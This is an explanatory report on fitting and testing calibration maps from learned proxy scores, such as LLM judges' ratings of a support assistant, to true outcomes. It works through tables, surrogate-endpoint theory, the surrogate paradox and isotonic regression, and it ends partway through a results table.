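# Calibration of learned proxies: fitting, testing and monitoring the map from a score to the outcome it stands for

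## Proxy scores, true outcomes and the map between them

A proxy score is an easily obtained measurement that people use in place of an outcome they care about but cannot observe in time, or lack the resources to observe in every case. Calibrating the score means finding out what value of the outcome to expect for each score. Meteorologists were doing this for rain forecasts by 1950, and medical statisticians have argued since the 1980s about when a laboratory test may stand in for survival. Newer proxies are learned, meaning that a trained model produces the score. In AI development, that model is often a large language model (LLM) that grades another AI system's answers.

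Write S for the proxy score and Y for the true outcome, the quantity a decision is about. A calibration map f converts a score into a predicted average outcome. It is calibrated when, for every score s,

f(s) = E[Y | S = s].

The right-hand side is a conditional expectation: take all the cases whose score is s and average their outcomes.

Many fields pair a proxy score S with a true outcome Y. For a streaming service, S may be a subscriber's engagement in the first week and Y whether they are still paying a year later. In a cancer trial, S may be a blood marker and Y the patient's survival.

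### Why people use a proxy at all

Online platforms usually use proxies because the true outcome takes too long to observe. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Experiments on these platforms typically last between three days and three months, while the business results the platforms want to improve take quarters or years to appear. The paper's standard example is a forecast of daily active users six months ahead, based on seven days of clicks, likes and return visits.

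With AI systems, the price of a label often matters more. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a method for calibrating LLM graders. In its benchmark, one label from the trusted grader cost sixteen times as much as one cheap score.

Then there is coverage. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* gives figures for customer support: satisfaction surveys went out after 39% of conversations and 21% of the recipients answered, which leaves a rating on about 8% of conversations. Fin sells the replacement, so it has an interest in making surveys look bad, but the number is not out of line with others. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, found ratings on 5.55% of 70,450 support conversations at a fundraising platform. (That paper too comes from a vendor of automated scoring.)

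### A support assistant and its judge

Suppose a company runs an AI support assistant. A second model, the judge, gives the assistant's answers in each of the month's 10,000 conversations a rating S from 1 to 5. A week later, 500 customers report whether the assistant solved their problem, and Y is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. The 500 conversations with both S and Y form the labelled slice, which Landesberg and Narayan call the oracle slice. The policy is the assistant's model, prompt and settings, so rewriting the prompt makes a new policy.

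Sorting the labelled slice by score gives the map directly.

| Judge's score | Labelled conversations | Problem solved | f(score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 160 | 128 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 100 | 96 | 0.96 |
| All | 500 | 300 | 0.60 |

Of the 160 labelled conversations with a score of 4, the assistant solved 128, so f(4) = 0.80. The company can now attach 0.80 to every other conversation that scored 4, including the thousands whose customers never replied. (Sixty cases at score 1 pin f(1) down only to within several percentage points.)

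The residual, Y − f(S), is the difference between a customer's actual outcome and the outcome the map predicts. At a score of 4, the map predicts 0.80, but each customer's outcome is either 1 or 0, so the 128 satisfied customers each have a residual of +0.20 and the 32 others each have −0.80. These residuals sum to zero because f(4) is the average outcome at that score. Calibration removes only the average error at each score, so individual errors remain.

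Potteiger's data contain a real example of such a map. GPT-5.4 read each conversation and estimated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5, the same scale customers used when they left a rating. A model score of 5 corresponded to an average customer rating of 4.7, a 4 to about 4.2, a 3 to between 3.4 and 3.6, a 2 to about 3.0, and a 1 to 2.0. Averaging the model's raw scores as if they were customer ratings would therefore understate satisfaction by about a point for conversations scored 1 or 2.

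Customers choose whether to answer surveys, so the labelled sessions may not represent the rest. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had a model score all 8,880 support sessions at a consumer-goods firm, only 537 of which had a customer rating. The average score was 2.91 over all sessions and 3.62 over the surveyed ones, which shows that low-scoring conversations are under-represented among the surveyed. That alone does not bias f, because f maps each score separately, but f would be biased if customers who answered had better or worse outcomes than those who did not answer at the same score. The 537 ratings cannot show whether this is so, because there are no outcomes for the customers who did not answer.

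### Correlation and calibration

A judge's correlation with human labels doesn't show whether the map from score to outcome is right, though teams commonly use it to defend the judge. In the support case, the correlation between S and Y is 0.61, which is high for a yes-or-no outcome, but the map could still be wrong. The true f appears below with two corrupted versions, one shifted down by ten points and one doubled.

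| Map | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Average prediction | Correlation with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| f − 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2f | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 1.20 | 0.61 |

The correlation in the last column is the same in every row because a correlation coefficient subtracts each variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes the effect of any added constant or positive multiplier. The doubled map is obviously wrong here, since no assistant can solve 192% of problems. If Y were revenue or days of use, the doubled numbers would not look odd.

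In practice, a proxy can overstate or understate the true outcome. Sigerson and colleagues cite a notification-badge experiment at Pinterest in which daily active users first rose by 7% and later settled at 2.5% above the comparison group. Here each experiment is one case, S is the early effect and Y is the lasting effect. Taking S at face value got the direction right but overstated the benefit almost threefold. In advertising-load experiments at Pandora, by contrast, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

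Such a proxy may still be good enough for choosing which changes to launch. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) re-examined 200 tests at Netflix and found that conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with the effects measured at day 63 about 95% of the time. But the early data identified at most 79% of the changes that would have been launched based on the day-63 results. Agreement about which changes help also doesn't establish that the proxy predicts how much they help.

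A judge that only marks answers right or wrong can go astray in a less obvious way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If θ is the true share of right answers, the judge will on average report

0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

A system that is right 50% of the time appears to be right 60% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time. The stronger system still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. Because the judge overrates the weaker system and underrates the stronger one, adding the same correction to every score would not fix both errors.

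*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compares candidate judges with human raters using two separate statistics, rank correlation for the ordering of scores and mean absolute error for what it calls calibration. Mean absolute error measures something broader than calibration in the sense used here. In the support case, f(4) = 0.80 is exactly right, yet the mean absolute error at that score is 0.32 because each outcome is either 0 or 1.

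A map that predicts 0.60 for every conversation doesn't separate good conversations from bad ones, yet its residuals average zero over the labelled slice if the mean outcome there is 0.60. Whether this matters depends on how strong a level of calibration the decision requires.

### Forecasters and trial statisticians

Weather forecasters met this problem first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened. Rain was more frequent when the forecaster had called it more likely, but when he gave a probability of 80% or higher, it rained only about half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, which amounts to applying a calibration map. He added that forecasts that match observed frequencies are useful only if many of them are near 0% or 100%.

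Sanders (1963) called the two skills *sorting* and *labelling*. A forecaster sorts occasions into classes from less to more likely, then labels each class with a frequency. Sanders showed that Brier's verification score is the sum of two terms, one measuring each skill. In the support case, correlation mostly reflects how well the judge sorts, and f supplies the labels. By 1965 the US Weather Bureau was circulating charts of stated probability against observed frequency. *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting* (Diemer, 1965) includes one for four years of forecasts from Salt Lake City.

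Machine-learning researchers took the term "calibration" from forecasters and often apply it to a model's confidence in its own answers. A chatbot is calibrated in this sense if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A judge's score, by contrast, rates another system's output and is tested against an event outside both models, such as a customer's report. A judge's certainty that a conversation deserves a 4 doesn't establish what outcome a 4 stands for. Potteiger's model attached a confidence label to each score, and the paper warns that the label describes how clearly the customer's words point to one number on the scale, not how sure the model is. *PRECISE* (2026) uses "calibration" in a third sense, for how close a judge's confidence scores come to 1 on relevant search results and to 0 on irrelevant ones, which Sanders would mostly have called sorting.

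The harder question of whether the map still holds under an intervention comes from medicine. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, credits the biostatistician Ross Prentice with the first formal definition of a surrogate endpoint. According to *Informed decision-making*, Prentice required that a test for no treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for no treatment effect on the true endpoint. To meet this requirement, the surrogate must capture the treatment's full effect on the true endpoint, a condition known as surrogacy.

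Correlation among past patients cannot establish that a marker will predict the outcome under a new treatment. Suppose that people with a low level of some blood marker live longer, and that a new drug lowers the marker without affecting the disease. The old map from marker to survival would then overestimate how long treated patients will live. The Prentice criteria for surrogates are strict, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, rates them as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Buyse suspects that they made people too pessimistic about surrogates in general.

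Economists later turned the idea into a prediction problem. Their surrogate index is the average long-run outcome given the early measurements S and background facts X, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes as E[Y | S, X]. This is f with X as an added input. Landesberg and Narayan apply the index to LLM judges, where answer length is a useful X because judges often give higher scores to long answers regardless of quality. Here a policy change corresponds to the drug, and a new prompt may raise scores in a way that doesn't help customers.

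### When the outcome is itself a proxy

The support company measured Y by asking customers. Many companies use a product metric instead. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes a "hard" resolution, which usually requires the customer to confirm that the issue is settled, from a "soft" one, which the system records when the customer leaves without asking for more help. A customer who gives up and telephones instead would count as a soft resolution. In August 2026, a user of Intercom's forum asked whether anyone tracks such customers (*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, 2026).

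Better metrics have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank scores support agents with LLM judges before release. Live tests then measure customers' willingness to recommend the service and the share of problems the agent settles without a human. The paper notes that a team can usually raise willingness to recommend by letting the agent settle fewer problems itself, for instance by passing frustrated customers to staff. It also reports a strong correlation between offline scores and live results. This supports using the offline scores to rank agents, but leaves open whether the live measures capture the true outcome. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, the trusted grader was GPT-5, so the labels are also model output, used in place of the human ratings or business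 results that a company would use.

There are then two maps, one from the judge's score to the metric and one from the metric to the outcome that matters. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes a similar stack, with LLM judges as a second calibration layer on top of conventional quality metrics. It warns that both layers can drift, meaning that the outcome a given score corresponds to changes over time.

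Chaining two accurate maps can produce an inaccurate one. Let R be 1 when the system records a resolution. Suppose that 96% of conversations with a score of 5 have R = 1, and that the assistant really solved the problem in 90% of all conversations with R = 1 and in none of the rest. Multiplying gives 0.86 as the solved share at score 5. But fluent, wrong answers may both get high scores from the judge and lead customers to leave without complaining. If so, the solved share among conversations with R = 1 and a score of 5 could be 75%, and the correct figure would be 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72. Multiplication works only if, once R is known, the score S gives no further information about the average outcome Y, so that E[Y | R, S] = E[Y | R]. To check this, the company needs some conversations with the score, the resolution record and the customer's own account of whether the problem went away.

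## Choosing which calibration claim a decision needs

The constant map, which predicts 0.60 for every support conversation, is good enough for reporting the share of problems solved but useless for choosing which customers to phone. "Calibrated" has several meanings, and the stronger ones take more labels to establish, so it helps to identify which one a decision needs before collecting any.

### Four claims, from weak to strong

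Mean calibration requires only that the errors cancel over a stated population:

E[Y − f(S)] = 0.

This is enough to report an average or total over that population, but it allows large errors at every score. Suppose the company moves each of its five predictions halfway towards 0.60, which gives 0.35, 0.43, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.78. The average prediction is still 0.60, but the assistant solved the problem in only 10% of the conversations that now have a prediction of 0.35.

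Calibration on the predictions rules out such a map:

E[Y | f(S)] = f(S).

Among cases with the same prediction, the average outcome must equal that prediction. This requirement suits a decision that depends on the prediction alone, such as phoning every customer below a cut-off. The constant map passes because it predicts 0.60 for every case and the average outcome is 0.60.

Calibration on the score is the definition this report began with:

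f(S) = E[Y | S].

The constant map fails here because conversations with a score of 1 have an average outcome of 0.10. Calibration on the score is a stronger claim than calibration on the predictions only when several scores share a prediction. If f is one-to-one, as the company's original map is, grouping cases by prediction or by score gives the same groups, so the two claims are equivalent. A map that merged scores 3 and 4 and predicted 178/260 = 0.68 for both would be calibrated on its predictions but not on the score. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* makes the same distinction in medicine, between the risk among people with given characteristics and the risk among people with a given prediction.

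Calibration given covariates adds background facts X:

f(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

Suppose the 160 labelled conversations with a score of 4 include 120 in English, of which the assistant solved 102, and 40 in Spanish, of which it solved 26. The map's 0.80 is right for the score as a whole, but the solved share is 0.85 in English and 0.65 in Spanish. A manager deciding whether to hire Spanish-speaking staff needs the 0.65 figure.

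### Thresholds on single cases

Suppose calling a customer is worthwhile when the chance that the problem is unsolved exceeds 60%, meaning the predicted outcome is below 0.40. At that threshold, a needless call loses 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 times what a useful call gains. The net benefit of a calling rule is then the number of useful calls minus 1.5 times the number of needless ones. On the 500 labelled conversations, the maps compare as follows.

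| Rule | Calls | Useful | Needless | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 140 | 114 | 26 | 75 |
| Map pulled halfway to 0.60 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 45 |
| Constant map (calls nobody) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call everybody | 500 | 200 | 300 | −250 |

The halfway map raises the estimate for conversations with a score of 2 from 0.25 to 0.43, just over the cut-off, so the company never phones 60 customers whose problems remain unsolved.

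Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, proved that calibration on the predictions makes a threshold rule safe in a particular sense: its expected net benefit is never below that of treating everybody or treating nobody. The argument is short. Let t be the threshold risk, and take n cases that all have predicted risk r. If the prediction is right on average, acting on all of them yields

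n[r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t)] = n(r − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when r is above t, so the rule acts only on groups where acting has a net benefit and skips only groups where it would have a net loss.

The guarantee is modest, since the constant map meets it while giving every case the same prediction. Calibration on the score gives the best rule that can be built from S alone, but a rule that also uses informative covariates can do better. In a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, a badly calibrated model did worse than the default strategies at some thresholds. Recalibration removed that harm, but the true model, which gave the correct risk for every type of patient, did better than the recalibrated one.

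A model that ranks cases slightly better can still lead to worse decisions. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two cardiovascular risk models, Framingham and QRISK2, on two million British patients. The two were about equally good at separating people who later had a cardiovascular event from those who did not (0.776 for Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance). But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2 would select 110.

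### The clinical hierarchy and multicalibration

Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Their moderate level is calibration on the predictions.

Weak calibration lies between those two. The analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the prediction and looks for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and not extreme enough if it is above 1, as with the halfway map. An ordinary logistic regression always passes this check on the data used to fit it, so the check is uninformative there. One of the paper's simulated models left out a strong interaction between two predictors and still passed, and only a flexible curve of outcomes against predictions revealed the error.

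Strong calibration requires the right average outcome for every combination of predictor values. For a map that uses only S, this is calibration on the score, and for one that also uses X, it is calibration given covariates. The paper describes strong calibration as utopian. In its simulations, four predictors with three values each produced 81 combinations, so with 100 patients many combinations contained one person and had an observed rate of 0 or 1. Predictions still did not match outcomes with 10,000 patients for fitting and 10,000 for checking, though they did with ten million of each. Strong calibration is much easier for a judge's five-point score, which has only five averages to get right. It becomes harder as a team adds language, topic, answer length and customer type as predictors.

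*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed an intermediate requirement called multicalibration. The analyst names a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires the predictions to be calibrated within each one. For every group G and every predicted value v, the average outcome E[Y | f = v, G] must be within a tolerance α of v, with some allowance for very small sets of cases.

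The motivating example for multicalibration is a bank that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. The prediction is calibrated over the community, but creditworthy members cannot borrow. Multicalibration protects them only if some rule in the collection can pick them out from the bank's data. Without such a rule, no other method could do much better with the same data.

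The number of labels needed depends far more on precision than on the number of groups. The paper starts with a deliberately crude bound, which it later improves. The crude bound grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of 1/α and of 1/γ, where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 doubles this bound, while halving the tolerance multiplies it by 64.

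### A calibrated map that picks the wrong policy

Suppose the support company tries two prompts, A and B, on equal numbers of conversations, and its judge gives only high and low scores. B produces longer, more confident answers, which the judge tends to score higher, so 70% of B's conversations get a high score, compared with 50% of A's. Among these high-scoring conversations, the outcome is good in 40% of B's and 80% of A's. The company pools the labelled cases from both prompts and fits one map, which predicts (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4)/(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.57 for a high score.

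| | Policy A | Policy B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a high score | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Average outcome at a high score | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Average outcome at a low score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average predicted by the pooled map | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| True average outcome | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

On the pooled data, the map satisfies mean calibration, calibration on the predictions and calibration on the score. It still ranks B above A, although A solves far more problems. Collecting more labels from the same pool would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

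The residuals show where the error sits. They average +0.12 under A and −0.12 under B, and they cancel in the pool. For any two policies,

true gap = predicted gap + (mean residual of A − mean residual of B),

which here is 0.18 = −0.05 + 0.23. The ranking is safe whenever the mean residuals of the two policies differ by less than the predicted gap. A map that overstates every policy by ten points therefore gets every level wrong and every ranking right. Landesberg and Narayan separate the two uses in the same way: a level claim needs a zero mean residual for the policy in question, and a ranking claim needs the map to preserve the order of the policies.

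Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, found that a similarly relaxed condition is enough for choosing which *Boston Globe* subscribers should get a discount. The predicted effect for each type of subscriber needs only the right sign to identify the better action, a condition they call sign preservation. When the sign is wrong, the newspaper loses revenue equal to the size of the true effect, so it loses little on subscribers who barely respond. In their first experiment, a targeting rule built on predicted long-term revenue did about as well as one built on the revenue the newspaper later observed, with no statistically detectable difference. Sign preservation is hard to judge in advance, though, because it depends on effects that nobody has measured yet.

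### Surrogacy and comparability

The condition that Prentice published in 1989 would rule out the reversal. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write it as

W ⊥ Y | S, X,

where W is the treatment, here the choice of prompt, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Once S and X are known, learning which prompt produced the answer must tell us nothing more about the outcome. In the example, the condition holds at low scores and fails at high ones, where the average outcome is 0.80 under A and 0.40 under B.

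Surrogacy alone does not justify a map fitted on old data. Athey and colleagues consider an experiment that records W, S and X but ends before anyone can observe Y, alongside an older data set that records S, X and Y but not W. From the older data, they estimate the surrogate index E[Y | S, X], then use it to fill in the missing outcomes. For each arm w of the experiment, the reasoning runs:

E[Y | W = w] = E[ E[Y | S, X, W = w] | W = w ], which is always true;

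= E[ E[Y | S, X] | W = w ], by surrogacy;

= E[ E_old[Y | S, X] | W = w ], by comparability.

Comparability means that cases with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in both data sets. Random assignment then lets the analyst attribute the difference between the arms to the treatment.

The two assumptions can fail separately. If the company's old data and its new experiment contain the same mix of prompts A and B, the pooled map is comparable across them, but the ranking still comes out backwards because surrogacy fails. If customers become harder to please under both prompts, surrogacy can hold within the experiment while the old map overstates both levels. Yang and colleagues describe a subtler failure of comparability. If only devoted readers normally open certain sections of a newspaper, reading those sections predicts that a subscriber will stay. But a discount might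 draw casual readers into the same sections without making them devoted.

Data of this kind cannot test surrogacy, because no case has both W and Y. Athey and colleagues therefore checked their method on a Californian job-training programme whose long-run results were known. They hid the long-term outcomes in Riverside and predicted them using data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Their estimate from six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records came close to the measured effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. This is good evidence for the method in job training with those records. They propose building a library of such checks, one kind of programme at a time, which implies that success in one field is weak evidence for another.

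Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that the standard surrogate index estimates what happens later if the treatment stops when the experiment does. But product changes usually stay in place and may keep affecting people directly. The paper's alternative carries the surrogates forward period by period. In two WeChat experiments with more than a million users each, it reduced bias by 59.8% relative to two simpler forecasts. The same problem arises when a company tests a prompt for two weeks and then keeps it for a year.

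### The surrogate paradox

Replacing prompt A with prompt B produces what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate that is positively related to that outcome.

The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors used the irregular beats as a surrogate for the risk of death and prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after that drug had suppressed their irregular beats. Patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

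*The Proximal Surrogate Index* describes several ways that surrogacy or comparability can fail, two of which help explain the trial's result. In the first, the surrogate and the outcome share an unobserved cause. Badly damaged heart muscle, for example, can cause both irregular beats and early death. A treated patient with few irregular beats may then have a sicker heart than an untreated patient with equally few, so knowing who was treated helps predict survival even when the count of beats is known. This could explain why suppressing the beats failed to help. It cannot by itself explain the extra deaths, because random assignment gave both groups similar hearts. The drugs must also have harmed patients in a way that the count did not capture, which is the second failure, a direct effect.

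### Mean transport, policy by policy

If a team can label a few cases under each new policy, it can rely on a weaker condition. For a map fitted under an old policy and applied to a new one, surrogacy between the two policies would make the average outcome equal f(S, X) at every score and covariate value. Comparability between the old data and the new policy's cases would do the same. Mean transport requires this only on average over the new policy's cases:

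E_new[Y − f(S, X)] = 0.

Landesberg and Narayan adopt this condition for LLM judges because it is exactly what an unbiased level claim needs, and a small labelled sample from the new policy can test it.

Mean transport does not require the map to be accurate at each score. Take the pooled map above, with predictions of 0.57 and 0.30, and a third prompt, C, that gets high scores on half its cases. Suppose the true averages under C are 0.47 at high scores and 0.40 at low ones. The map's prediction for C overall and the true average are both 0.435, so mean transport holds although the map is wrong by ten points at both scores. A threshold rule could easily go wrong, and so could next month's level claim. If easier questions raise C's share of high scores to 80% and the true averages at each score stay the same, the map will predict 0.52 when the true average is 0.46. Mean transport is therefore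 a property of one policy on one population of cases.

In the table below, each claim has to hold for the policy and the cases that the decision concerns.

| Decision | Example | Claim the map must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one case | Phone this customer if the predicted chance of a solved problem is below 0.40 | Calibration on the predictions, to do no worse than phoning everybody or nobody; calibration on the score, to make the best use of S |
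| Level claim | The new prompt solves 60% of problems | Mean calibration under the new prompt |
| Ranking claim | Prompt A solves more problems than prompt B | Mean residuals for A and B that differ by less than the predicted gap; equal mean residuals if the size of the gain matters |
| Subgroup claim | The assistant solves 55% of problems raised in Spanish | Mean calibration within the group; multicalibration if staff apply thresholds across many overlapping groups |

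## Fitting the map from labelled outcomes

Before anyone labels a conversation, the support company needs to write down what counts as a solved problem. Otherwise each labeller will decide separately how to label a customer who came back two days later, or one who asked for a human halfway through. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, defines the outcome for a support agent as an issue resolved with no hand-off to a person and no further contact within seven days, which settles both cases.

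If the definition of the outcome includes a waiting period, the label also isn't ready until that period ends. If the company labels conversations after three days, it will count some customers who return on day five as successes, and the map will predict success rates that are too high.

### Sampling cases to label

The simplest labelled slice is a random sample of the conversations the company wants to make claims about, but rare scores get few labels. The company can sample those scores more heavily, provided it sets and records each conversation's chance of selection. For example, it could spread 500 labels evenly over the five scores.

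| Judge's score | Conversations in the month | Labelled | Chance of a label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 100 | 1 in 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 100 | 1 in 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 100 | 1 in 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 100 | 1 in 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 100 | 1 in 20 | 20 |

If the averages at each score are the same as before, the solved share in this slice is 0.52, because the slice has too few conversations that scored 4. Counting each labelled conversation in proportion to its weight restores the correct 0.60. A line or curve needs the weights because it combines cases across scores, but a table of averages by score doesn't, since all conversations with the same score had the same chance of selection.

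With surveys, nobody knows each customer's chance of replying. Suppose customers whose problem the assistant solved are twice as likely to reply as the others. At a score of 3, where the assistant solved half the problems, two out of three customers who reply will report success. Across the five scores, the fitted map gives success rates of 0.18, 0.40, 0.67, 0.89 and 0.98, but the true rates are 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.96. Weighting by score can't correct this because the distortion occurs among customers with the same score, and collecting more replies only makes the wrong estimates more precise.

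Landesberg and Narayan deliberately created a similar distortion using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They changed the share of positive outcomes in the labelled slice without changing the test data, where about 51% of outcomes were positive. When 30% of the labelled outcomes were positive, the calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low, and when 70% were positive, it was 0.14 too high.

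The misclassification correction from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* had almost no bias in the same test. It estimates how often the judge passes right and wrong answers, and those rates don't change when the slice contains more right answers. But it was less precise, with a typical error of 0.032 on an undistorted slice, against 0.009 for the calibrated map. The correction would fix a volunteer survey only if, among customers with the same outcome, those who reply get the same scores as those who don't.

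A more dependable remedy is to draw a random sample of customers and follow up until most have answered. Suppose 60% of those sampled at some score reply, and 80% of the replies report success. The true share of successes among everyone sampled at that score must lie between 0.48, if none of the customers who didn't reply had their problem solved, and 0.88, if all of them did. With the 8% response rate that Fin reported for ordinary surveys, the range would be too wide to use.

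### Tables, lines and curves

With five possible scores and a few hundred labels, the company can simply use the table of averages. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) use such a table, with one outcome rate per range of scores, on a large experiment platform where measuring daily with an LLM was accurate but impractical.

A linear map, f(s) = a + bs, has only two numbers to estimate. It can predict values below 0 or above 1, which makes no sense for a probability. The logistic map avoids this by bending the line into an S-shape:

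f(s) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bs)).

Machine-learning researchers call it Platt scaling, after John Platt, who published it in 1999 as a way to turn a classifier's output into probabilities. Both maps fit the original 500 labels reasonably well.

| Judge's score | Labels | Average outcome | Linear map | Logistic map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
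| 4 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The two-number maps need fewer labels because every label helps to place the whole curve. At a score of 1, the table's average comes from 60 cases and has a standard error of about four percentage points, while the logistic map's prediction has a standard error of about two. But the logistic map's figure assumes the true relationship is logistic. If it isn't, part of the error will remain however many labels the company buys.

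At the other extreme, random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine many decision trees, so they can fit a map of nearly any shape and use several inputs at once. With a few dozen labels, they can also fit noise in the sample.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression is designed for the common case where a team trusts the order of a judge's scores but doesn't know what curve the outcomes follow. It fits the non-decreasing map from score to outcome that has the smallest sum of squared residuals on the labelled slice. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which dates from 1955, finds that map by averaging the outcomes of neighbouring scores when they are out of order.

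Take five equally frequent scores with mean outcomes of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

1. Start at the lowest score. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 is a rise, so leave both alone.
2. Going from 0.5 to 0.4 is a fall. Replace both values with their average, 0.45.
3. Look back. The value before the pair is 0.2, which is below 0.45, so the pair can stay as it is.
4. Continue upwards. The values 0.7 and 0.9 are in order, and the algorithm stops.

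The fitted map is 0.2, 0.45, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9. Its mean is still 0.54, because pooling replaces a group of outcomes with their average, which leaves the total unchanged. If one score has more labels than its neighbour, the average is weighted by the number of labels. For example, with 300 labels averaging 0.5 and 100 averaging 0.4, the pooled value would be 0.475.

After pooling two scores, the algorithm checks the lower scores again, because the pooled mean can fall below theirs. If the lowest score had a mean of 0.47, it would be above the pooled mean of 0.45, and the algorithm would merge all three scores at 0.457.

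Isotonic regression needs more labels than a logistic map when the score is continuous. If the relationship rises smoothly, isotonic regression's error at a typical score shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a correctly specified logistic map. Isotonic estimates are especially unreliable at the ends of the score range. If the three highest-scoring labelled conversations ended well and the fourth did not, the isotonic map will predict certain success at the top from only three cases.

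### When higher scores go with worse outcomes

Sometimes a higher score really does go with a worse outcome, and a map that never decreases can't represent that. Suppose the judge gives its 5s mainly to long, confident answers, and the assistant solved 128 of 160 problems at a score of 4 but only 65 of 100 at a score of 5. Isotonic regression merges the two scores at 193/260 = 0.74, which is six percentage points too low for the 4s and nine too high for the 5s. If a new prompt moves answers from 4 to 5, the predicted average will stay the same even if the assistant is solving fewer problems.

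The fall from 0.80 to 0.65 is 2.6 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 yes-or-no labels at each score, the fall from 0.5 to 0.4 in the worked example above would be about one standard error, and pooling would be sensible. A team can therefore start with a monotone map and check whether any reversal recurs in labels it didn't use for fitting.

Landesberg and Narayan use monotonicity to stabilise the fit and don't require it to hold exactly. But a map that is monotone in the score alone can't repair a judge whose higher scores predict worse outcomes, which is one of the failures that motivate their paper. The version they recommend relaxes the restriction.

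### Adding answer length and other inputs

Their recommended map takes two stages, and can use a covariate such as answer length:

1. Fit a flexible regression of the outcome on the score and the length. Its prediction is an index, g(S, X).
2. Rank the labelled cases by the index and run isotonic regression of the outcome on the rank.

The final map must rise with the index, but an answer with a higher score can still get a lower prediction if it is longer. Suppose the first stage computes the index as 0.2 times the score, minus 0.25 if the answer is long. A long answer with a score of 4 then has an index of 0.55, below the 0.60 of a short answer with a score of 3. The isotonic stage corrects the scale of the index and keeps the average prediction equal to the average outcome in the labelled slice.

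Landesberg and Narayan compared the options on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, each answered by five policies. The table shows their results averaged over different sample sizes and numbers of labels. The error column excludes one deliberately unhelpful policy.

| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Typical error in a policy's average (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
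| Isotonic map on the score | 91.8% | 0.022 |
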